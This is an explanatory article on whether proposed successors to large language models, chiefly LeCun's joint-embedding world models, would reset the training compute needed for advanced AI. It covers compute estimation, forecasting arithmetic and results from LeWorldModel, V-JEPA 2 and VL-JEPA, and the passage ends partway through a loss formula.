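# Proposed successors to large pretrained language models, and whether they would reset the compute needed for advanced AI

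## Pretrained models, training compute and what a reset would mean

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. As of December 2026, the most capable general AI systems, including commercial chat assistants and software agents, are built around them. Some researchers expect another kind of system to replace them. Their candidates include networks that predict an abstract description of a scene instead of words, agents that learn only by trial and error, systems that search for short programs, and algorithms modelled on the brain. Language models took an enormous amount of computation to produce, so each proposal also raises the practical question of whether a successor would have to repeat that computation, would need far less or far more, or could build on what already exists.

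### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. They start out random, so the model's output is random at first too.

Developers then gather a very large body of text and computer code and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that slightly reduces the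 loss. After training on trillions of tokens, the network is called a pretrained model, or base model.

Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large corpus. Pachocki also holds that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Most advocates of a successor would dispute that.

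A base model continues text but does not dependably answer questions or finish jobs, so developers adapt it. They usually show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward, such as writing code that passes its tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

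### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. It measures total work, as a kilowatt-hour does, not speed.

For a language model the total is easy to estimate. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the corrections to the weights costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. Hence the standard rule:

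training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that the research institute Epoch AI gives in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule counts only the parameters a model activates for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, so analysts must add that compute separately. Many developers disclose neither number the rule needs. Analysts then multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, or work backwards from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.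 An error of that size could account for the whole difference if a rival is claimed to need half the compute, but it hardly matters if the claim is a hundredth.

By convention, "training compute" covers only the final run that produced the model, though the experiments beforehand can use more. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the whole development effort probably used more. The gap between final-run and total compute is likely to be at least as wide for a new approach, because nobody has yet found the recipe for its final run.

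### The largest run so far

An Epoch AI summary page lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is probably out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Axios reports that the company trained it in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) at a site in Texas (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

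Those accounts give the number of chips, not operations, so estimating the total takes some guesswork. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. If the run lasted three months, 100,000 of them would have done about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The total could be twice as high with 8-bit arithmetic, and it would be lower with a shorter run. Josh You of Epoch AI gave a similar estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. The standard chip at the time was the H100, which is roughly 40% as fast as a Blackwell chip. The best current estimate for the largest run is therefore about 10^27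 FLOP, though it could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

Not all strong models need that much compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

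According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from training budgets, which have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the rest from chips, whose performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. This pace may not last, because the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI argues in a study of who uses AI compute that once these laboratories hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

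### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, ask when somebody will be able to afford a large enough training run. The calculation needs the compute that the target requires (R), the largest run affordable today (C) and the factor by which affordable compute grows each year (g). The wait in years is then

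log(R / C) / log(g)

R is by far the hardest to know. Forecasters commonly estimate it by extrapolating from how language models' capability has risen with compute. This assumes that past spending is still relevant. Each earlier run supplied a data point, and paying for it also built up the data centers, datasets and engineering knowledge that make the next run possible. But the compute itself does not usually carry over, because developers usually pretrain a new flagship model from random weights. A run of 10^28 FLOP then needs the full 10^28 FLOP, however much compute earlier runs used.

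If language models do not lead to advanced AI, the line describes the wrong approach. A change of approach alone leaves R unknown and could lower it as easily as raise it, so it does not show that advanced AI is a long way off, as people often conclude. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and recommends extrapolating from language models even if something else replaces them, arguing that the replacement would probably start where they stopped.

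R also matters to regulators. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Several proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring the few computing clusters big enough for dangerous training runs, and backslashN worries in the post that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough too. A successor that needed little compute would cause that problem sooner.

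### What a "new paradigm" may replace

Astral Codex Ten's post treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layer networks from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from 2017. Reinforcement learning from human ratings produced chatbots in 2022, and in 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A critic who thinks the field went wrong in 2017 still accepts the earlier steps, so it is useful to ask how far back each proposal branches off.

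Dates are only a rough guide to that, and it is more exact to ask which part of the present method a proposal changes. It can change the training objective, which is what the network is scored on. For a language model, that is predicting the next token. It can change the architecture, which is how the network's parts are connected. In a transformer, the representation of each token draws on those of the other tokens around it. It can change the source of data, which is now mostly text that people wrote. It can also change the division between training and use. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, however many conversations it then has.

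A proposal may change one of these and keep the rest. A joint-embedding network changes the training objective but can keep the transformer. Continual learning removes the division between training and use, but could still start from a pretrained model. What a proposal changes affects what can carry over. A new architecture usually makes old weights useless, though the old data remains as useful as before. An agent that learns only from its own experience doesn't use that data, but it may keep the old architecture.

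There is some evidence that an approach that discards existing training data would lose more efficiency than one that discards the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes, including changes in architecture, had made it 3.7 times more efficient. But the experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP, tens of millions of times below the largest runs, so an architecture that helps only at scale would have performed poorly in them.

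### Four channels of reuse

What exists today can pass to a new approach in four ways.

- Weights: the new system starts from a trained network or contains one. OpenAI's o3 was no fresh start, since Epoch AI thinks it likely that the company built its reasoning models on a base at least as capable as GPT-4o.
- Data made by models: a language model writes a million worked solutions or labels a million video clips, and a new network trains on them.
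- Research done by models: Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, described GPT-6 Astra directing 20 to 50 other agents while it started, checked and stopped training runs, for about $100 over two days.
- Chips and software: by the estimate of Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, a single site could by late 2025 repeat the whole of GPT-4's training in about a day and a half, and those chips will run any method that consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

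When a new system uses existing models' weights or outputs, its fresh compute must be counted separately from its inherited compute. Fresh compute is what the system's own training uses, and inherited compute is what others already used to make the existing models. For example, a robot controller might take 10^22 FLOP to train on top of a language model that took 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who has the language model needs only the 10^22 FLOP, but anyone who must first make one needs about a thousand times as much. Reports of startling efficiency often give only the fresh compute.

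In the strict sense, a reset is a change of approach after which earlier models contribute nothing to training. The compute used to train those models then no longer counts toward the total, and forecasters must estimate the compute needed from scratch. Even so, the break is rarely complete. A team can train a network from random weights on raw video, without using any language model's weights or training on its outputs, and still use the same chips and have a language model write the code. Only an approach that ran badly on existing chips would lose the benefit of that hardware too.

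### An invented example

All the figures in this example are made up, except the growth rates. The largest language models have been trained with 10^27 FLOP, the most any developer can currently use for one run, and they need 10^28 to reach some target, such as doing the whole job of a research scientist. A rival approach might need 10^25 or 10^29 FLOP to reach the same target from scratch, or 10^26 on top of an existing language model. The table shows how long the developer with the most compute must wait before it can take each route, if the compute available for one run grows 5-fold a year, as it has historically, or 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip supply.

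| Route to the target | Fresh compute (FLOP) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Wait at 5× a year | Wait at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model | 10^28 | 0 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Cheap rival from scratch | 10^25 | 0 | none | none |
| Costly rival from scratch | 10^29 | 0 | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Rival on top of an existing model | 10^26 | 10^27 | none | none |

If a rival method needed only 10^25 FLOP to train, compute would no longer be the obstacle. Assuming training compute grows fivefold a year, the richest developer could have paid for such a run almost three years ago, and a developer with a hundredth of its current budget can pay for one today. The arrival date of advanced AI would then depend on when somebody finds the method, which compute trends cannot forecast.

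If language models can reach the target at 10^28, they get there before the rival that needs more compute, and the date does not change. If they cannot reach it at any size, the wait grows from 1.4 years to 2.9. A tenfold increase in the compute requirement therefore adds about 17 months at the historical rate, or two and a half years at the slower one.

When a proposed successor builds on an existing pretrained model, how soon a developer can start depends on whether it has that model's weights. The leading developer has them and can start at once. A smaller developer with 10^26 FLOP of compute can also start at once if it can get the weights. Otherwise it must train the base model too, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If its compute grows fivefold a year, it must wait about 18 months.

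The language-model requirement would not stay at 10^28 FLOP while a rival matured. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss figures alone cannot show how much of this came from larger runs and how much from better methods, but there is direct evidence of better methods outside OpenAI. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports that its recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading openly available Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The largest laboratories may already have part of that advantage, since Magic could not test their base models. If the full factor of 50 applied to the example, the requirement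 would drop from 10^28 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without a change of paradigm, and the richest developer can already afford that much.

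## Joint-embedding world models trained from scratch

The proposal closest to a full reset is to train a model from random weights on video, without text. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind computer vision. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue the idea. The proposal centers on a network that LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, a text or a situation. A JEPA predicts the embedding of whatever is missing or comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next token and a video generator predicts pixels.

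### LeCun's case against language models

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could learn to plan. He proposed an agent with a predictive model of the world, built-in motivations, and a hierarchy of joint-embedding networks that predict at several levels of abstraction and over several lengths of time. LeCun has since spoken more bluntly about language models, and his statements rest on three premises.

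One argument for predicting embeddings instead of pixels is that the world is too unpredictable to generate in detail. Nobody watching a video of a windy field can work out where each blade of grass will be a second later. A network that predicts embeddings can leave out the grass and still represent the path of a ball rolling through it. Yann LeCun says in an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail. He told a computer-vision conference in September 2026 that predicting pixels is a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

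Another premise is that text conveys only limited information about the world. LeCun says that language models "are limited to the discrete world of text", and cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving are easy for people and hard for machines. A toddler knows, without having read anything, that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

The last premise is about planning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports on an April 2026 lecture in which LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the state that would result if an agent took an imagined action in the current state of the world. An agent with such a model can predict the results of different actions before choosing one. LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without doing so might be dangerous.

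LeCun concludes that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and he repeated this in July at a conference covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). But he told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to a replacement.

Only the premise about unpredictable detail favors a JEPA in particular. If text is too narrow, training on video should help regardless of the training objective. A video generator that responds to actions also predicts their consequences, so it meets LeCun's definition of a world model.

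### What generative models already do

The claim that generating detail must fail is not literally true. A network that must give a single answer, and is penalized for every wrong pixel, does produce a blurred average of the possible futures, but modern video generators avoid this by picking one plausible future at random. The start-up World Labs announced in *Atlas* (2026) that its model generates up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses, and keeps the scene consistent as the camera moves. The model invents details such as grass, which is good enough for many purposes.

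A weaker version of the claim, that models trained to produce output that looks right learn physics badly, is better supported. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 papers on world models, most of them generative, and compared the models with what a conventional simulator can do. They found that the models can already replace a simulator's interaction and controls in particular settings. But objects still appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long videos, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the models learning which images tend to follow which, rather than the laws that produce those sequences.

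That favors JEPAs only if they do better, and the survey gives little evidence either way. Of the 163 papers that built a system, 100 used the two main methods of generating video and only 5 used joint embeddings, but the survey excluded papers on networks that learn embeddings without actions. Only 6 of the 163 let a user query the state of an object or a physical quantity while the simulation runs. A JEPA's predictions are even harder to inspect because they are lists of numbers with no picture.

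Models that generate images can also be used for planning. The Dreamer systems compress images into a compact state, learned partly by reconstructing those images, and then practice acting within their own predictions. Wang and colleagues write that the third version trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and that another team used Dreamer to train a real robot.

LeCun's premise about planning now looks too strong as a claim about language models. GPT-6 Astra spent two days directing other agents through a series of training runs, which would have been hard to do without some expectation of what its actions would lead to. But planning is easier in software, where an agent can run a command, read the result and usually undo it. The premise is more persuasive for a robot arm holding a glass, because the arm can't undo dropping it.

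### How a JEPA learns

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a JEPA small enough to explain in full. It consists of two networks. The encoder, with about 5 million parameters, turns each video frame into an embedding of 192 numbers. The predictor, with about 10 million, takes that embedding and an action, and outputs a guess at the embedding of the next frame:

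z_t = encoder(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = predictor(z_t, a_t)

Here o_t is the frame at time t, a_t is the action, z_t is the embedding, and the hat marks a prediction. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the one the encoder computes when the next frame arrives:

L_pred = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

This loss doesn't work on its own, because in a JEPA the encoder produces both the predictor's input and the answer it has to predict. If the encoder outputs the same 192 numbers for every frame, the predictor only has to repeat them. The loss is then exactly zero, but the embeddings contain no information, a failure researchers call collapse. Language models avoid this problem because the text fixes the right answer, so the network can lower its loss only by predicting better.

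Earlier systems prevented collapse in several ways. Some compute the target with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, which works in practice but has little theory behind it. DINO-WM takes its encoder from DINOv2, an image network that Meta had already trained on about 142 million images, and keeps it fixed. This rules out collapse, but it means DINO-WM relies on the compute used to train DINOv2. PLDM trains everything from scratch, but its loss has seven terms, with six weights to tune.

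LeWorldModel adds one term, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which pushes the embeddings in each batch toward a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder maps every frame to the same point, leaving no spread, so it gets a high penalty.

Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult. SIGReg instead picks 1,024 random directions and measures how far each embedding lies along each one, which turns the problem into 1,024 lists of ordinary numbers. It compares every list with the standard bell curve and averages the mismatches:

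SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) × Σ T(Z·u_m), for m = 1 to M

Z is the batch of embeddings, u_m is the m-th direction, and M is 1,024. T is the Epps–Pulley statistic, which approaches zero as a list comes to match the bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a cloud with the right shape along every direction has the right shape overall. The full loss is

L = L_pred + λ × SIGReg(Z)

with λ set to 0.1. The two terms pull against each other. The prediction term favors embeddings that are easy to predict, and SIGReg favors embeddings that differ from frame to frame. The network can satisfy both by spreading its embeddings along features that vary but can be predicted, such as the position of a block. The balance matters, because at λ = 0.5 SIGReg dominates and performance drops sharply.

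### Planning toward a picture of the goal

Training uses recorded frames and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task. To give the trained model a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a goal embedding, z_g, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted end state lies closest to it:

cost(a_1, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Here it is five, and each step covers five time steps of the simulation. The planner starts with 300 random action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, draws 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times. It then carries out the resulting plan and plans again from the new frame.

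A single plan can therefore take 300 × 5 × 30 = 45,000 predictions. LeWorldModel finishes in under a second and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens. When Maes and colleagues replaced the search method with plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single plan to improve it, success on their main test fell from 96% to 26%.

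### LeWorldModel's results and limits

The team tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks, against DINO-WM and PLDM.

| Task | What the agent must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block to a target position | LeWorldModel 96%, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% |
| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a target pose | LeWorldModel ahead of both |
| OGBench-Cube | Move a cube with a robot arm, in 3D | DINO-WM slightly ahead of LeWorldModel |
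| Two-Room | Steer a dot through a door into another room | Both rivals ahead of LeWorldModel |

A 15-million-parameter network trained from scratch roughly matches one that relies on a large pretrained encoder. The four-point lead on Push-T deserves little weight because it comes from 50 test cases and three training runs per system, and changing one training setting (dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor) raised LeWorldModel's own score from 78% to 96%.

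One of the paper's experiments directly tests LeCun's premise about detail. When the team added a third loss term that made the network reconstruct the pixels of each frame, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. Reconstruction probably made the embedding hold visual detail that doesn't help with pushing a block. The result is consistent with LeCun's argument, though it comes from one simple task.

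Another experiment favors pretraining. Maes and colleagues tested how well simple formulas could recover physical quantities from the embeddings. With LeWorldModel's embeddings, the formulas recovered the position of the robot's gripper very accurately but hardly anything about its rotation, with a correlation of 0.12 compared with 0.83 for DINO-WM. They suggest that DINO-WM did better on rotation because its encoder was trained on a far larger and more varied set of images.

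The paper lists several limits. The model plans only over short horizons, because prediction errors add up. It needs recordings that cover the environment well, which for Push-T meant 20,000 expert episodes. It also needs to know which action went with each frame, and most video doesn't record that. The model may have done poorly on Two-Room because the scenes there vary in too few ways to fit a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution well. To reduce the amount of data needed, the paper proposes pretraining on large, diverse collections of video, which would make the method require much more compute.

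The current model takes very little compute to train, only a few hours on one GPU according to the paper. If that means four hours on an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip with a peak of 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 40% of its peak, the total is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly 500 million times less than the largest language-model run. The comparison favors the JEPA because pushing a block around a screen is a much simpler task than writing software, which the language model can do.

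### V-JEPA 2: learning from a million hours of video

Meta had already trained a much larger JEPA on real video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, trained encoders of 300 million to 1 billion parameters on 22 million samples containing more than a million hours of internet video, along with a million still images. During training, the network sees only parts of a clip and predicts the embeddings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, the researchers computed the target embeddings with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

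V-JEPA 2 started from random weights and trained without text, but an earlier model, DINOv2, helped select its training data. The largest source was a collection of YouTube videos, which the team cut into 316 million scenes. They used DINOv2 to find scenes that resembled those in smaller, well-curated datasets, and kept 115 million. In a test on a smaller model, this selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. In the previous section's terms, V-JEPA 2 reused an existing model's outputs, though that model had learned from images alone.

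The encoder learned a good deal about what people do. One benchmark shows part of a cooking video and asks what the cook will do one second later, allowing five guesses. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, and the best earlier system, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6. Even the 300-million-parameter encoder beat it, with 32.7. That supports the premise that text is a narrow channel, at least against language models from 2024. (Meta also paired V-JEPA 2 with a language model, to answer questions about video.)

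Accuracy rose with scale, as it does for language models. More data, a larger encoder, longer training and higher-resolution video each helped, and together they raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%.

#### What the training cost

Training the largest encoder on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single A100 GPU. The team instead used clips of 16 small frames for the first 240,000 steps and 64 larger frames for only the last 12,000. This cut the GPU time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years.

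At 40% of peak speed, an A100 performs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Full-resolution training would therefore have taken about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reduced-compute schedule about 2.8 × 10^22.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token provides a check. V-JEPA 2 cuts video into small blocks and treats each as a token, so a short clip has 2,048 tokens and a long one 18,432. At 3,072 clips per step, the whole run comes to 2.2 × 10^12 tokens. Multiplying by six and by a billion parameters gives 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule is rough here because the encoder skips the hidden blocks, while the second copy of the encoder adds work. The chips may also have run below 40% of peak. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes slow video loading as a bottleneck that leaves GPUs idle when researchers train world models.

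A fair estimate of V-JEPA 2's training compute is 1 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of what GPT-4 used and about one 50,000th of the largest training run so far. Going from LeWorldModel's simulated block to real video took about 10,000 times as much compute, and nobody knows how many more increases of that size lie between V-JEPA 2 and a system that could do a scientist's job.

#### Robot planning

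V-JEPA 2 was trained on video without action data, so it could not yet plan. To make V-JEPA 2-AC, the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on top of it, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the gripper's movements. One pass through that video takes about 10^18 FLOP, so even a few hundred passes would take far less compute than training the encoder did. V-JEPA 2-AC would therefore inherit most of its compute from V-JEPA 2.

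The team then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It planned much as LeWorldModel does, searching for actions that would bring the predicted embedding close to that of a goal image. For comparison, they ran Octo, a model trained to imitate robot actions from over a million recordings. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

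| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the team also planned the robot's actions with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot reached target positions in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. The difference in speed is the best evidence for LeCun's practical argument that predicting thousands of futures is feasible in embeddings but very slow in pixels. However, this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with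 Cosmos, and the team was developing a rival model. Some later systems avoid the slow search by outputting actions directly, and Wang and colleagues list Cosmos Policy among them.

Assran and colleagues report that their robot needed human help. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For picking and placing, they gave the planner pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, because it could not plan that far ahead by itself. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A user also has to supply a picture of the finished job, which is awkward outside a laboratory. The team leaves goals stated in language to future work.

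### AMI Labs and the 2026 preprints

AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is based in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-care AI company Nabla, as chief executive. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, which Tech Times says is reportedly the largest seed round in European history. The company wants to build systems that understand the physical world, keep a lasting memory, reason and plan. In June it had about a dozen people and no product, and expected its research to take years.

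If AMI Labs spent half of this money renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, and ran them at 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations a second, it would get almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 10,000 times what V-JEPA 2 used. The small runs published so far therefore reflect the stage of the research and are poor evidence that the approach will keep needing little compute.

AMI Labs' own progress is hard to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch report, gives the company as its example of secrecy. Tech Times calls two preprints from May 2026 the first rigorous public sign of whether the science is on track. LeCun co-wrote both, but no author lists AMI Labs as an affiliation.

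One of the preprints is a mathematical proof. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when a JEPA's embeddings capture the quantities that really govern a scene, such as positions and speeds. Call those hidden quantities z. The network never sees them, only images that depend on them in some complicated way. The training method, LeJEPA, uses SIGReg and asks that two successive views of a scene have similar embeddings. In the case they analyze, each hidden quantity follows a bell curve and drifts at random:

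z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η

Here z′ is the value in the next view, η is fresh random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible embedding is then Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so the network recovers the true quantities exactly, apart from the choice of axes.

The core of the proof splits any embedding into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlation between one view and the next is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. If ρ is 0.9, those are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Anything nonlinear makes successive embeddings less alike, so training removes it. The embedding may still be a rotated version of z, but this is harmless for planning because rotation doesn't change the distances between points.

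The same paper proves a converse that limits the result. When a world's hidden quantities are independent of each other and change by adding random noise, with statistics that stay the same over time, the guarantee holds only if those quantities follow bell curves. Much of ordinary life doesn't meet these conditions, since a door is either open or shut, and a cup's position depends on the hand holding it. LeJEPA may still learn useful embeddings in such a world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

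Even where the guarantee holds, the axes are arbitrary, so a single number in the embedding may mix an object's position with its color. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up from October, has the stricter goal of recovering each hidden quantity separately, up to order and sign, still without reconstructing pixels.

The other May preprint, *stable-worldmodel*, is less encouraging. It provides a shared set of simulated tasks for testing whether a trained model still works when researchers change a scene's color, shape, lighting or physics. Planning success drops sharply after mild visual changes. Maes and colleagues point out that a model can do well on standard benchmarks while modeling the dynamics wrongly, because those tests stay close to the training data. At their present scale, joint embeddings evidently keep too much of the irrelevant appearance that LeCun argued they would discard while preserving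 the underlying structure.

### Atlas, a world model built to scale

World Labs also trains its world model, Atlas, from scratch, but it rejects LeCun's premise about detail. It pretrained Atlas on text, images, video and 3D data together. Atlas is a transformer that generates what comes next, as a language model does, except that it ties every image to a position in space. Given two or three photographs of a place, it usually reconstructs the scene faithfully, and it invents plausible detail for whatever the photographs don't show. World Labs reports that Atlas outperforms the best models built only for 3D reconstruction.

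World Labs also says that Atlas improves with more training compute, and expects this to continue. The company gives no figures, so its statement cannot be used to estimate FLOP. But the statement does commit the company to the familiar strategy of training each better model with more compute than the last.

The version of Cosmos that Meta's team tested has 7 billion parameters and learned from 20 million hours of video, making it seven times as large as V-JEPA 2, with about 20 times as much video. If it went through that video once and turned each hour into about as many tokens as V-JEPA 2 did, its training took about 140 times as much compute as V-JEPA 2's. That is roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a seventh of GPT-4's total, and the model still could not pick up a cup. A developer who gave up on language models for world models of this kind would have to start again from random weights,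 and might well need more compute than before.

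## Joint-embedding models that borrow from language models

When joint-embedding models have to handle language, researchers have mostly borrowed parts of existing language models or kept token prediction in the training. In early 2025 LeCun was advising researchers not to work on language models, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, but later that year he co-wrote VL-JEPA and LLM-JEPA, which both build on them. If a JEPA needs the parts it borrows, rather than just using them as a shortcut, it also needs the compute that went into the language model.

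### How VL-JEPA works

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, built a model at Meta that takes a video and a question and predicts the embedding of the answer. A conventional vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images, would write the answer token by token. VL-JEPA has four parts:

- The vision encoder turns frames into embeddings. It is the 304-million-parameter version of V-JEPA 2, which the team kept frozen for most of the training.
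- The predictor takes those embeddings and the question, and guesses the embedding of the answer. It starts as the last eight of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model, and has 490 million parameters. It also uses Llama's table of token embeddings.
- The text encoder turns the correct answer into the embedding that the predictor should have guessed. It starts as EmbeddingGemma-300M, a Google network built to produce embeddings of text.
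- The decoder turns a predicted embedding back into words. It plays no part in the main training, and a user runs it only when text is needed.

Chen and colleagues argue that embeddings are easier to predict than words because a question can have many right answers. In their example, the question is what happens when someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct. They share no words, so a model that predicts tokens must learn each wording separately. A good text encoder puts both answers near the same point, which gives the predictor a single target.

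This only works if the text encoder gives similar embeddings to the two sentences, which describe the same event. VL-JEPA started with a pretrained encoder from Google, whose *embeddinggemma 300m* model card lists about 320 billion tokens of training data.

Because the text encoder continues to train alongside the predictor, the two could collapse by giving every answer the same embedding. The team prevented this with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which in effect trains them to match each video to its own answer among the N answers in the batch.

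L = −(1/N) × Σ log [ exp(ŝ_i · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(ŝ_i · s_j / τ) ]

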